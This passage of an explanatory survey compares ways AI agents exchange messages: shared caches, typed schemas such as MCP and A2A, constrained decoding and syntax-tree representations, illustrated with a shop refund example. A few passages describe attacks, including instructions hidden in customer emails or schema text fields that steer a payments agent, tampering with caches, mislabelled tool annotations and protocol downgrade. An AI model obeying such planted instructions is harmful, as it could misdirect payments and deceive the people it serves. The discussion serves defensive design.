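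With a small receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, and three different senders, the method scored 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than exchanging text and was on average 2.5 times as fast. However, the models that exchanged text had no comparable training. Fu and colleagues also trained a fuser with a second copy of the receiver as the sender, and the results suggest that much of the gain had little to do with communication. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the receiver scored about 37 per cent alone, 46.4 per cent with its own copy and just under 48 per cent with a different model. Using a different model instead of a copy therefore added only about 1.5 of the 11 points.

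A separate fuser for each pair also becomes impractical as the number of models grows. Ten models would need 90 fusers to communicate in both directions. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) instead trains a shared numerical space, with one converter into it and one out of it for each model, so ten models need only 20. An intermediate representation reduces the number of converters in compilers in the same way, but nobody can read the shared space. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) transfers caches between models of different sizes without training any converter.

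### Whether the receiver uses the message

A higher score doesn't prove that the receiver used what the sender knew, because extra numbers in the cache might help for other reasons. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this by giving the receiver a cache from the wrong question. In one set of tests, only the sender saw a list matching four invented names to code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, LatentMAS on Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a list that couldn't answer the question, it got about a quarter right, roughly the rate for guessing among four options.

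On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone, the right cache made almost no difference. The same model scored 93.68 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems with either the right cache or the wrong one. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4 points. This fits the earlier result from *PACE* that messages add no information when all the agents start with the same evidence.

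Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found more mixed results with the same system. On 60 competition mathematics problems, messages raised the score of the smaller of their two models by 15 points, and 8.3 of those points remained when the message came from a different problem. The sample is small, so the exact share of the gain that depended on the messages' content is uncertain. Still, the results support Cheng and colleagues' view that a benchmark gain alone doesn't show that the messages conveyed any meaning.

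Cheng and colleagues also ran the invented-names test on the released version of Cache-to-Cache and found no sign that it transmitted the private facts. It got 114 to 117 of 500 questions right with the correct cache, and 104 to 126 with the wrong one. The test may have been unfair to Cache-to-Cache, which requires both models to read the same input. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out this requirement in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* and propose a converter without it. The requirement would be a serious limitation for a shop whose payments agent has never seen the returns policy.

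Like LatentMAS, *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive result. The researchers tested diffusion models, which revise a whole draft repeatedly instead of writing it word by word. They split the two facts needed to answer a science question between two agents. Accuracy was 80.8 per cent with the right hidden message and 46.8 per cent with one from another question.

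### Ambiguity against opacity

Sharing a cache would help with some of the misunderstandings about Lee's refund. The planning agent's cache covers the returns policy, so the payments agent would receive the policy's definition of "unopened" along with the instruction. But the planning agent could also send the policy as text. Zou and colleagues prove that, between copies of one model, receiving the cache is equivalent to receiving the sender's outputs directly. The cache saves computation and includes steps the sender didn't write down, but it can't settle whether the 50 dollars include postage if the sender never considered that. Agents that use text can at least ask, and misreadings were among the errors that debating agents repaired more easily.

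The main objection to internal states is that people can't read them. If Lee receives the wrong refund, the shop can't tell from the message which agent made the mistake. The harness can still block a payment above 50 dollars when the payments agent requests it, but only if somebody has separately given the harness that limit. Liu also reports evidence that checks on the visible text can miss tampering with the cache.

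Fu and colleagues suggest that caches could improve privacy because they don't expose the text, but Liu lists leakage from internal states among the threats. A cache built from the planning agent's whole context would include the customer's emails, and any instructions hidden in them could influence the agent that handles the money. The two agents were separated partly to prevent this.

There is also a practical obstacle, because agents have to read and alter the internals of both models, which usually requires published weights. Developers who rent a model from a commercial provider normally can't do this. Those who can may have to retrain their converters when one model changes, whereas a new model can read an English sentence straight away. Two models may still interpret that sentence differently, however, and only an outside test of shared terms would reveal the difference.

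Liu proposes using internal states between closely connected agents, and plain language between organisations or where people need to supervise. Agents could also send both, with a short readable statement alongside the cache and a cryptographic signature binding the two. The signature would prove that nobody had altered either part in transit, but not that the two agree, so the statement could read "at most 50 dollars" while the cache came from a discussion of refunding all 120.

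## The view that messages should be typed

If a message is a record that has to fit a schema, ordinary code in the harness can check, reject, route or log it without running a model. The harness can do little with a cache or an English sentence except pass it on. People who favour typed messages think this advantage is worth the work of designing the fields in advance.

### Why use types

Their main argument is that typed fields expose errors at the point of submission. With a typed field, the harness could have rejected the cron error as soon as the coding agent submitted it, while that agent still had the context to correct it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect models to tools and data, follows this principle. Its current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), require servers to validate every tool input. For example, if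 a model tries to book a flight for a past date, the server can return an error explaining that the date must be in the future. The client should show this error to the model so it can try again.

Types also make it easier to replace one agent without changing the others. If two payments agents accept the same record, the shop can switch between them without changing the planning agent's code. Microsoft (2026) makes this argument for A2A (Agent2Agent), a standard for messages between agents. Developers using Microsoft's software can swap a local agent for a remote one without changing the code that calls it. However, the new agent might interpret `item_unopened` as "unused", and the calling code would not reveal the difference.

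*The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) traces this approach to earlier booking assistants, which usually needed new training data for each service they supported. In 2019, Google released more than 20,000 conversations to test whether one model could use an unfamiliar service after reading a schema with plain-language descriptions. Schlapbach regards MCP as the same idea in commercial use.

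Finally, fixed fields let ordinary software route and record messages. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, each web request now repeats the method and the tool's name in its headers, so a gateway can authorise the request without reading the rest. A shop could use this to let only the planning agent call the refund tool. It could also log every refund by order number and amount. Extracting these from English sentences would require a model or fragile pattern matching.

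### The refund as a schema

Here is a possible schema for the refund record, written in JSON Schema, the notation that MCP uses:

```
{ "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "action":     { "enum": ["refund", "exchange", "decline"] },
    "order_id":   { "type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{4}$" },
    "max_amount": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 500 },
    "currency":   { "const": "USD" },
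    "condition":  { "enum": ["item_unopened", "item_unused", "none"] } },
  "required": ["action", "order_id", "max_amount",
               "currency", "condition"],
  "additionalProperties": false }
```

The `enum` entries are closed lists, so the planning agent can't invent a condition that the payments agent has never seen. The maximum of 500 is the shop's limit for any refund, while the 50 in the instruction is the limit for this order. Because `condition` is required, the planning agent can't leave it out, as it might in a sentence. It has to write `none` to request an unconditional refund. The last line rejects any field that the schema doesn't list.

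The schema would still accept a `decline` with an amount of 50, although an extra rule could forbid that combination. It would also accept a limit of 200 dollars on an order that cost 120. To catch the second error, the harness would have to look up the price in the shop's database, because the message doesn't include it.

### How constrained decoding works

Validation takes place after the model has written its message. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid one, and works as follows:

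1. Software converts the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that determine which sequences of characters are allowed.
2. While the model writes, a parser keeps track of its current position in the grammar, known as the *parser state*.
3. The model calculates a probability $p_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary, as it would without the grammar.
4. The software builds a *mask*. It sets $m_i$ to 1 if the grammar could still complete the text after token $i$, and to 0 otherwise.
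5. It removes the blocked tokens and *renormalises* the remaining probabilities, scaling them up so that they add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{m_i\,p_i}{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}.$$

6. It chooses the next token using these new probabilities, updates the parser state and returns to step 3.

Suppose the planning agent has written everything up to the value of `condition`. To keep the example small, assume that its vocabulary has only five tokens and that each is a whole value:

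| Token | Model's probability | Mask | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `seal_intact` | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| `item_unopened` | 0.24 | 1 | 0.60 |
| `item_unused` | 0.12 | 1 | 0.30 |
| `none` | 0.04 | 1 | 0.10 |
| `unsure` | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.40, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.40, which keeps their relative odds the same. But the model can no longer choose its preferred token, which describes the returns policy most precisely, or express doubt. If the software samples at random from the new probabilities, about one message in ten will authorise a refund with no condition, and every message will fit the schema. A developer could reduce this risk by adding `seal_intact` and `unsure` to the list.

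Constrained decoding guarantees that a message parses and fits the schema if the grammar matches the schema and the model stops where the grammar allows. But the model may run out of tokens before it closes the last brace, and some implementations support only part of JSON Schema and may ignore numerical limits, so the harness should validate the finished message.

Constrained decoding also changes how often the model writes each valid message. A model might be equally likely to begin a record with either of two tokens, but finish a valid record 10 per cent of the time after the first and 90 per cent of the time after the second. If the developer let the model write freely and discarded the invalid records, 10 per cent of the remaining records would begin with the first token. With constrained decoding, half of them would, because the mask allows any token that can still lead to a valid record,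 however unlikely the model is to complete one.

### What MCP and A2A specify

The current MCP specification is version 2026-07-28, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap schedules the next for 30 March 2027. An MCP server lists its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description, an `inputSchema` for the values it accepts and, optionally, an `outputSchema` for its results. A result can contain `structuredContent`, which must fit the output schema if there is one, and `content`, which can be text, images, audio or files. MCP doesn't require constrained decoding, so a developer can let the model write freely and rely on the server to reject a bad call.

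A2A is at version 1.0, which Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* describes as its first stable specification. If the shop used it, the refund might proceed like this, in the terms of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*:

1. The planning agent reads the payments agent's *agent card*, a JSON document with its identity, skills, address and login requirements.
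2. It sends a *message* consisting of one or more *parts*. A part can contain text, a reference to a file or structured data.
3. The payments agent opens a *task*, which has a unique ID and a state, such as working, completed, failed or rejected. For a simple request, it could reply with a message instead.
4. When the task is complete, the payments agent returns its output, for example a receipt, as an *artifact*, which also consists of parts.

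A2A doesn't define the fields of a refund. The original English sentence and the JSON record are both valid contents for a part, and the state "completed" doesn't confirm that anyone checked the seal. Both standards leave a good deal to free text:

| Item | What the standard types | What can remain free text |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tool | Name and input schema | Description of the tool and its fields |
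| MCP call | Arguments, according to the tool's schema | Any argument whose type is just "string" |
| MCP result | Structured content, if there is an output schema | Text content |
| A2A agent card | Address, capabilities and login requirements | Descriptions of skills |
| A2A task | ID and state | The work that the agent has to do |
| A2A message or artifact | Its parts and the kind of content in each | The content itself |

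Descriptions can determine what a typed value means. A weather tool in the MCP specification returns `temperature` as a number, and only the field's description gives the unit as Celsius. A server that returned 72, meaning Fahrenheit, would pass validation. The tool's `location` field is as ambiguous as the one in Agora's weather protocol. Schlapbach therefore thinks that complete meaning should take priority over precise syntax, and that descriptions should explain when and why to use a tool. For a departure city, he would specify the airport's three-letter code instead of just requiring a string.

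But longer descriptions take up more of a model's context. Schlapbach cites evidence that the schemas for a few dozen tools can fill 40 to 50 per cent of it. Showing the model a short summary of each tool and loading the details on request saves most of these tokens but requires two to three times as many tool calls.

He also wants every tool to be labelled according to whether it only reads data, changes it or destroys it. MCP already has optional annotations that describe a tool's behaviour, but clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server could label its refund tool read-only, so the harness still needs its own list of tools that can move money.

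Another weakness of MCP is that a tool can return the same information as both text and structured data. The maintainers acknowledged on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog in August that a server's developer can't know which version a client will show to the model. In one example from the specification, a tool returns two users as a structured list with their ID numbers, and also as a sentence with their names and email addresses but no IDs. A model that sees only the sentence can't use the IDs in its next call, even though the server returned a valid record. The maintainers plan to redesign this part of the protocol.

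### When sender and receiver use different versions

A schema may change while agents are still using the old one. A2A 1.0 changed the values used to report a task's progress. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, `working` became `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. Suppose the shop upgrades its payments agent to 1.0 but leaves the planning agent on version 0.3. The payments agent refunds Lee and reports `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`, while the planning agent's harness is waiting for `completed`. Depending on its code, the harness may raise an error or treat the state as unknown and keep waiting. If it later stops waiting and repeats the instruction, Lee may get a second refund.

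To avoid such mismatches, a 1.0 client must send its version number with every request, and a missing number means 0.3, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A payments agent that supports both versions can then give the old client an answer it can parse. But if a developer upgrades a client to 1.0 and forgets to send the number, the agent will treat it as a 0.3 client and may send answers it can't parse.

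Both standards also try to give developers time to adapt. When A2A renames a field, the old name should remain available until the next major version, and MCP allows at least twelve months before it removes a feature. This helps because, as *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* points out, different teams often maintain the agents in one system and release updates at different times.

These version numbers apply to the protocol, but the shop's own refund schema can also change. An MCP client may store a server's list of tools (for five minutes, in the specification's example) and so send a call based on an outdated schema. If the new schema adds a required field, the server will reject the call and the client can fetch the list again. But if the shop decided that `max_amount` now includes postage and kept the field's name and type, old messages would still pass validation, and the payments agent would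 apply the limit in a way the planning agent didn't intend. To prevent this, the shop would have to treat a change of meaning as a new version, even if the fields stay the same.

### Agreeing on a shared context before starting work

Two of the nine protocols that Sander and colleagues classified let agents negotiate the format of their messages while they are running. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) proposes two layers above HTTP so that agents can also agree on what their terms mean. The lower layer would standardise a message's envelope and its purpose, such as a request or a refusal. A2A and MCP already cover much of this. The upper layer would establish a *shared context*, a versioned schema that defines the terms, tasks and parameters for a subject such as travel or payments.

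One agent begins by listing the contexts it supports. The other chooses one and says where to find the schema, and the first agent confirms the choice. Each agent's software then checks every message against this schema and makes the definitions available to its model. For Lee's refund, the context might define `item_unopened` as "the manufacturer's seal is intact". The payments agent would then have the relevant part of the returns policy without receiving everything in the planning agent's own context.

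In Fleming and colleagues' example, an agent wants a flight from LAX in Los Angeles to New York "for next Tuesday". The schema requires two airport codes and a date. The software fills in LAX and the date but can't choose an airport for New York, so it sends a query in a fixed format. The booking agent replies with JFK, LGA and EWR as options. Fleming and colleagues call this process deterministic, in contrast to a conversation between two models.

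The query's format is fixed, but some program first had to recognise that "New York" was ambiguous and decide which Tuesday the agent meant. Elsewhere in the paper, Fleming and colleagues mention "next Tuesday" as something a receiving agent might guess wrongly, but in the example the software chooses a date without asking. The schema ensures that the message contains a date, but not that the agent asks for clarification when it should.

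Free text also remains inside the shared context. In a supply-chain example, a retailer tells a wholesaler how it would respond to a change in demand. The message has separate fields for the condition and the response, but both contain ordinary text, such as "demand increases by 10%", which leaves the period unspecified. An attacker could also put instructions for the wholesaler's model in these fields, and the message would still be valid. Fleming and colleagues regard detecting such attacks as an unsolved problem. For now, they suggest controlling which agents may use which terms and how often.

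An attacker could also tamper with the negotiation. For example, they could intercept the first message and delete the newest version of a payments context from the list, so that the agents settle on an older one with a known flaw. To prevent this, agents could require a minimum version and accept only contexts that a recognised authority has signed.

Getting organisations to write the contexts may be a bigger obstacle. FIPA-ACL, an agent language from the early 2000s, had a field for naming a shared vocabulary but no procedure for agreeing on one. Fleming and colleagues blame its limited success partly on the effort that formal vocabularies required. Their simpler schemas might reduce that effort, but Marro and Torr's objection that standards take years would still apply. Fleming and colleagues list a prototype as future work and report no experiment, so it is unclear whether their layer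 would reduce misunderstandings enough to justify the extra steps.

MCP's July 2026 release supports a more limited form of clarification. When information is missing, a tool can return a request for it with a schema for the answer, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. A refund tool could use this to find out whether the 50 dollars include postage, but only if its developer anticipated the question or the tool uses a model that can detect the ambiguity.

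### A typed calculus for combining agents

Types can also describe a whole system of agents. Qin Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, applies the *lambda calculus*, a minimal formal language for defining and combining functions. In this version, a call to a model is a function from text to text, or $\text{Str} \to \text{Str}$. Other constructs represent tools, memory, a choice between branches, and loops with a maximum number of steps. If one component turns type $\tau_1$ into $\tau_2$ and another turns $\tau_2$ into $\tau_3$, the rule for connecting them is

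$$\frac{e_1 : \tau_1 \to \tau_2 \qquad e_2 : \tau_2 \to \tau_3}{e_1 \gg e_2 : \tau_1 \to \tau_3}.$$

Liu proved several properties of this language in Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof. One is *type safety*, which means that a correctly typed system either produces a value of the expected type or fails at a *guard*, an explicit test that the developer has added. Another is that a loop with a limit of $n$ steps always stops within $n$ steps, provided that each call to a model or tool returns, though real calls may time out. The proofs assume that a model always gives the same answer to the same input.

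Other claims lack a machine-checked proof. Liu says that an agent with at most 20 steps and a price of one cent per call cannot cost more than 20 cents. The argument assumes one call per step, but Liu's own test of the limit counts two per step, one to the model and one to a tool. If both calls cost a cent, the agent could cost 40 cents.

Liu also built a checker that looks for defects in agents' configuration files, such as an empty prompt or a loop with no way to finish. It reported errors in 786 of 835 public configurations, or 94.1 per cent. Liu calls these files "structurally incomplete", but the agents may still work, because developers often put the missing information in separate Python code. This is especially common with CrewAI, the framework behind more than half of the files. Manual inspection confirmed 27 of 50 reported errors from other frameworks, a precision of 54 per cent.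 When the checker could also read the Python code, it recognised 22 of the 23 false alarms. A revised rule for endless loops identified 88 configurations with no visible way to stop, which is probably a better indication of how many need attention.

None of these checks tests whether one agent understands another. Because every model accepts and returns text, the planning agent and the payments agent both have the type $\text{Str} \to \text{Str}$. The rule allows a developer to connect them in either order, and the planning agent could send a recipe instead of a refund instruction without a type error. Liu chose this simple type because it fits how current agents exchange text, and left richer types for structured output to future work. A developer could already add a guard that tests each message against the refund schema. But the guard would run only when the agent sends a message, like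 validation in an ordinary harness, and it can fail even in a type-safe program.

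## The view that agents should share a syntax tree or other intermediate representation

The refund schema lets the harness check five fields, but not how they relate to one another. Leaving those relations to convention works for one action with one condition, but less well when the planning agent writes "refund the headphones if they're unopened, exchange the cable, and email Lee either way". Some researchers therefore want instructions to be written as a tree or another intermediate representation (IR), so that code can check the relations too.

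### The compiler argument

An IR reduces the number of translators, and the saving grows with the number of formats. A business that may have to turn any of six formats into any other needs 30 one-way translators if it joins them pairwise, but only 12 if it translates each format into one IR and back. For $n$ formats, the numbers are

$$n(n-1)\ \text{without an IR} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2n\ \text{with one.}$$

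Pairwise translation and a shared intermediate representation (IR) require the same number of translators for three formats, but pairwise translation requires more than an IR beyond that. Adding a seventh format, for example, would require 12 new pairwise translators, but only two with an IR.

Language models weaken this argument because they can write translators on demand, as Marro and Torr propose. But somebody still has to test each translator, and 12 are easier to test than 30. An IR also requires two translations per message instead of one, and it must be able to represent every distinction that matters in any of the formats. If the card processor treats goods and postage separately and the IR has a single amount, the translator has to drop that distinction.

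### The refund as a tree

Here is the syntax tree for the refund again, this time with a variable:

```
let x = the item in order A-1042
└─ only-if
   ├─ unopened
   │  └─ x
   └─ refund
      ├─ x
      └─ at most
         └─ 50 USD
```

The `let` node introduces the name `x`, which every node below it can use. Programmers call `x` a *bound variable*. The tree uses `x` twice, so the item whose condition matters is also the item the shop refunds. The limit sits under `refund` because it applies only to the refund.

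Code can check that every name in the tree is bound by walking down from the top, keeping a list of the names introduced so far, and stopping at any name that isn't on the list. If the planning agent had written `y` under `unopened`, the harness would reject the message. The flat record has no names to check. Its `item_unopened` is a single fixed string, so if Lee had ordered headphones and a cable, the record would not show which item the condition applied to.

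Code can also check which action a condition governs. If the planning agent wants to email Lee either way, the email goes beside the `only-if` node, not below it. If the shop required a condition on every refund, the harness could enforce this by checking for one above each `refund` node. A flat record with a list of actions and a list of conditions would look the same whether the condition restricted the refund, the email or both.

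Finally, code can compare instructions that agents have worded differently. "If the item in order A-1042 is still unopened, give Lee back up to $50" should produce the tree above. Before comparing two trees, the software renames their variables in a fixed order and sorts any branches whose order doesn't matter. Flat records can match too, but they may match even when the instructions have different meanings. "Refund only if unopened, and email Lee" would produce the same two lists as "refund, and email Lee only if unopened".

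A mismatch between trees is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than a match is of agreement. "Unless the item has been opened" might produce a different tree from "only if the item is unopened", even though the shop would pay in the same cases. A model also usually has to turn the sentence into a tree first, and it may do this wrongly.

Agents can share a tree and still use typed messages, because JSON records can contain other records. A schema can describe which nodes may go inside which, but it can't check that every name is bound, so the harness needs extra code for that.

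### Compiling instructions into workflows

Most systems that use such structures today give them to a single agent. Their results are therefore evidence about whether models can work with trees and graphs, but only indirect evidence about whether sharing these structures would help two agents understand each other better.

Wang, Zheng and Wei (2026), in *COVENANT*, compile written instructions, such as a shop's returns policy, much as a compiler handles source code:

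1. Code splits the document at headings, numbered steps and paragraphs. A model labels each piece and extracts its actions, conditions and alternatives.
2. Code assembles these into a tree of steps, sequences and branches.
3. Code converts the tree into a *control-flow graph*, whose arrows show which step may follow which.
4. While an agent works, a controller keeps track of the current step and shows the agent only that step. If the agent's result passes the checks for the step, the controller moves on. Otherwise it explains the problem and asks the agent to try again.

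Under a returns policy, the agent would have to establish whether the seal is intact, and it would see the refund step only if the answer led to that step. Wang and colleagues prove that the graph contains exactly the same paths as the tree. The proof doesn't cover whether the model read the document correctly, so a tree that misrepresents the policy would produce a graph with the same errors.

The researchers tested the system on 120 cases from three benchmarks, with five kinds of agent and five models. Success rates rose in all 25 combinations of agent and model, and the overall rate rose from 43.2 to 73.1 per cent. Agents controlled by the system made 1.26 times as many model calls and took about 2.5 times as long. They also used software adapted to each benchmark, which corrected some of their proposed actions, so the tree may not account for the whole gain.

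In a smaller comparison of 85 cases, one agent solved 40 per cent alone, 70.6 per cent when the controller chose each next step from the graph, and 74.1 per cent when the controller also checked the content of each step. On the full set of 120, those content checks slightly lowered the score. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having the controller, rather than the model, choose the next step.

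On airline tasks, success fell by 4 points. One task was to cancel every single-passenger booking that met certain conditions, and the controlled agent often cancelled only one. In 24 of the 25 combinations, the agent did worse on this task with the controller than without it. The grammar for the trees has no loop, so a tree cannot directly represent "repeat this for each booking", which is easy to state in the English policy.

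*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) starts from traces of successful runs instead of a written policy. A compiler agent reads the traces and writes a graph with three kinds of node. An EXECUTE node runs ordinary code, a DECIDE node asks a model a question with a limited set of answers, and a GENERATE node lets a model write freely. Free text can never determine the next step. For the refund, an EXECUTE node would look up Lee's orders, a DECIDE node would choose which order the customer means, and a GENERATE node would write to Lee.

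The researchers compiled three recurring tasks, such as moving a phone alarm and disabling the others, into workflows. The workflows solved all 30 new cases, while the original agent solved 29. The median workflow run cost 98 times less and was about 76 times as fast, and the savings covered the cost of tracing and compiling after 31 to 50 runs. The new cases used unfamiliar data, but every instruction had already appeared in the traces. When the compiler had only one trace, it treated details such as the direction of the alarm change as fixed parts of the procedure, and the alarm workflow solved only 4 of 10 cases.

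The same traces also produced different graphs, which matters more for agents that would share an intermediate representation. Three compilations of one task had 20, 15 and 19 nodes, and all three solved every new case. A program that compared these graphs would report a disagreement even though they behaved the same. In earlier trials, three compilations of the same traces also required three different kinds of input, so software that could call one couldn't call the others. Two agents could therefore use the same kinds of node and still be unable to exchange workflows. García-Carrasco and colleagues had to specify the input in a separate document.

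### Editing trees instead of text

Programming agents usually change a file by quoting the old text and supplying its replacement. The edit fails if the quotation is slightly wrong or matches two places in the file. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets an agent refer to parts of a program by name, such as a method within a class. One tool returns the complete function or class. Another inserts, replaces or removes it, and rejects any edit that would leave the file with a syntax error.

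On 500 real problems in Python projects, GPT-5's success rate rose only from 66.0 to 67.2 per cent, and the smallest Qwen model's fell from 13.2 to 13.0. GPT-5-nano improved from 19.6 to 40.4 per cent, largely because runs that ended without any edit fell from 233 to 36. Most of the six models also read 12 to 38 per cent fewer tokens. The interface helped most where a model had trouble with the mechanics of editing, so newer models, which have less trouble, may benefit mainly from lower costs.

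*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to formal proofs. Its agent, AoA, writes each proof step as a JSON tree. A theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, runs the step and attaches any remaining goals to the branch where they arose. A node's number gives its position, so 2.1.4 is the fourth step towards the first subgoal of step 2. The agent can see what it still has to prove without searching through a file by line number.

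On problems that both systems solved, an Amazon agent that edits proofs as text cost 2.3 to 4.7 times as much as AoA, assuming equal use of caching. Because the two agents also use different proof languages, Xu and colleagues built a text-editing agent for AoA's language, Minilang. On 31 program verification problems, this agent solved 80.6 per cent and AoA solved 93.5 per cent. Where both succeeded, the text-editing agent used 3.9 times as many tokens. These results are fairly good evidence that the tree itself helps. On easier mathematics problems, however, AoA wrote more tokens than the text-editing agent, because a proof in JSON is longer than the same proof as text.

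The study also addresses the concern that models won't have seen a new IR in training. Claude Opus 4.5 came out before Minilang's large collection of proofs, yet with AoA it solved 98.6 per cent of 73 mathematics problems. Minilang resembles the way people write proofs, which probably made it easier to learn from a schema and a description.

### Letting code write the command

In the systems above, the agent performs the steps or writes the code. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) tested a narrower role, in which the model only fills in a form. The task was to answer questions about a program using Joern, a code-analysis tool with its own little-known query language. If a user asks how input reaches the database query in `processOrder`, the model fills in a JSON form with the type of search, the starting point, the end point and the columns to show. Ordinary code then converts the form into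 a Joern query.

On 20 tasks, with three attempts each, all four models did better when they filled in the form than when they wrote the query directly. Qwen 72B rose from 43.3 to 58.3 per cent and Llama 70B from 30 to 55 per cent. The smaller models gained only 3 to 5 points because 35 to 47 per cent of their attempts failed, mostly due to an invalid form. Constrained decoding could prevent many of those failures. All four models date from 2024, so the exact gains may not hold for current models.

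The form helped most when it had a place for the relation the question asked about. On questions about the flow of data, which has a start and an end, Qwen 72B improved from 33.3 to 71.4 per cent. On questions that combined several kinds of search, it stayed at 44.4 per cent. Both large models always filled in the form as the schema required, but 42 to 45 per cent of their results were still wrong.

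Narasimhan also found that different queries can return the same correct result. When Qwen 72B wrote its own queries, 26.7 per cent were identical to the reference query, but 43.3 per cent returned the right result. Like the varying workflow graphs, this suggests that a difference in structure is not always a difference in meaning.

### Which systems pass trees between agents

| System | What the structure represents | Who uses it |
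|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A written policy | A controller, which gives one agent one step at a time |
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | A recurring task | Ordinary code, which calls a model where a node requires it |
| Kim and colleagues | Program code | A single agent |
| Xu and colleagues | A proof and its remaining goals | A single agent, which can delegate one branch |
| Narasimhan | A question about program code | Ordinary code, which turns it into a query |

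AoA comes closest to passing a tree between agents. It can start a subagent to prove one goal and limit the subagent's context to the branch below that goal. But Xu and colleagues don't measure whether the subagent understands its task better than it would from a written description. None of the five studies compares a tree with an English sentence or a flat record as a message between agents with different instructions, which is the comparison needed for the refund example.

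### An earlier attempt at a common language

The idea of a shared intermediate representation for agents is older than language models. *A Common Semantic Basis for BDI Languages*, by Dennis, Farwer and colleagues, described an intermediate language called AIL in 2007. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and BDI languages such as AgentSpeak, 3APL, Jadex and METATEM let programmers write agents in terms of the agents' beliefs and goals. The researchers wanted a compiler from each language into AIL, so that a single verification tool could check programs in all of them.

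The languages used the same words for different things. A "plan" could be something the programmer wrote or the agent's own list of pending actions. In AgentSpeak, an "event" could be a change in the environment or the agent's commitment to a goal. A "goal" could be an "achieve" goal, which an agent keeps until it believes it has succeeded, or a "perform" goal, which it drops as soon as it has chosen the steps.

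Agents could interpret even the `only-if` node in the refund tree in two ways. AgentSpeak and 3APL check a plan's condition once, when the agent adopts the plan, while Jadex also allows conditions that the agent must check at every stage. Suppose the payments agent confirms that Lee's item is unopened and starts preparing the refund, and the warehouse then corrects its report. The agent will pay if it checks the condition only at the start, but it will stop if it checks at every stage.

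AIL removes this ambiguity by attaching a condition to each step separately. A compiler can attach the condition to the first step alone or repeat it for every step. Dennis and colleagues also give exact rules for how an agent's state changes when the agent executes each construct. The refund tree would need such rules too, because two agents that agree on the shape of a tree may still execute its nodes differently.

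To cover several languages at once, AIL needed some constructs with overlapping functions, and its designers expected to translate large fragments of most languages, but not all of each one. They had not yet built the compilers for AgentSpeak and 3APL, so the paper describes a design and gives no evidence that translated programs kept their meaning.

### A current proposal for messages

*Semantic Interlingua Layer Protocol (SILP)* (Hwang, 2026) proposes an intermediate representation specifically for messages between agents. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. The draft has no standing as a standard, and its current version expires on 22 January 2027.

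A SILP message has one main action, a list of arguments, a list of conditions and a list of fallback actions. Agents can carry it inside an MCP or A2A message. Software can write the same content as JSON or as a line resembling program code. The refund might look like this:

```
if state(item,unopened): refund(order=A-1042,limit=50)
```

The draft requires that converting a message into either form and back preserve the action, arguments, conditions and fallbacks. The conversion starts from the IR, so this requirement doesn't cover the earlier step in which a model turns an English instruction into a SILP message.

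SILP supports only some of the checks that the refund tree allows. It has no variables, so nothing connects `item` in the condition with order A-1042 in the action. Its conditions apply to the whole message, so a sender who wanted to email Lee whether or not the condition holds would have to include the email twice, as a second action and as a fallback. Messages can be compared only if their senders choose the same names, but one agent may write `limit` and another `max`. Every argument is a string, so SILP would accept a limit of "fifty", which the ordinary refund schema would reject.

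A potentially more dangerous rule lets senders add extra fields to arguments and conditions, and requires receivers to silently ignore any they don't recognise. Hwang lists `operator`, which holds symbols such as "<=", as a common extra field. A receiver that didn't know this field could read "budget at most 500" as "budget 500" without reporting an error.

The draft recommends 13 verbs because each is a single token in all six tokenizers Hwang tested. "Refund" isn't among them, though the schema would accept it. Using a single-token word shortens messages but doesn't make two models interpret the word the same way. The schema is also useful only if it is built into the software. One of the draft's own examples breaks it with a request ID that contains g and h, where only hexadecimal digits are valid.

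### The objection to a universal tree

Agents also work on policies, configuration files and other material that no single syntax tree covers. Huang (2026) argues in *ATM* that agents don't need a complete tree for every language and file format before they can coordinate. ATM deals with agents that are trying to change the same set of files. For each format, software called an *adapter* identifies the parts an agent might change, such as a function, a configuration entry or a range of text, and declares what each part depends on. Huang calls these parts *atoms*.

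Before any agent writes to the shared files, a broker, which is ordinary code, compares the atoms the agents want to change. It can allow the changes in parallel, combine them, put them in order or block them. If an adapter doesn't yet cover part of a file, the broker creates a temporary atom for that part. If it still can't establish that two changes are compatible, it makes one wait or refuses it.

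Suppose one agent edits the shop's returns policy while another edits the payment settings, and both files contain the 50-dollar limit. The broker can stop the agents from setting different limits at the same time if an adapter declares that the two passages are connected. Otherwise, it may allow both changes and leave the shop with two limits. Huang therefore assumes that adapters will report too many dependencies rather than too few.

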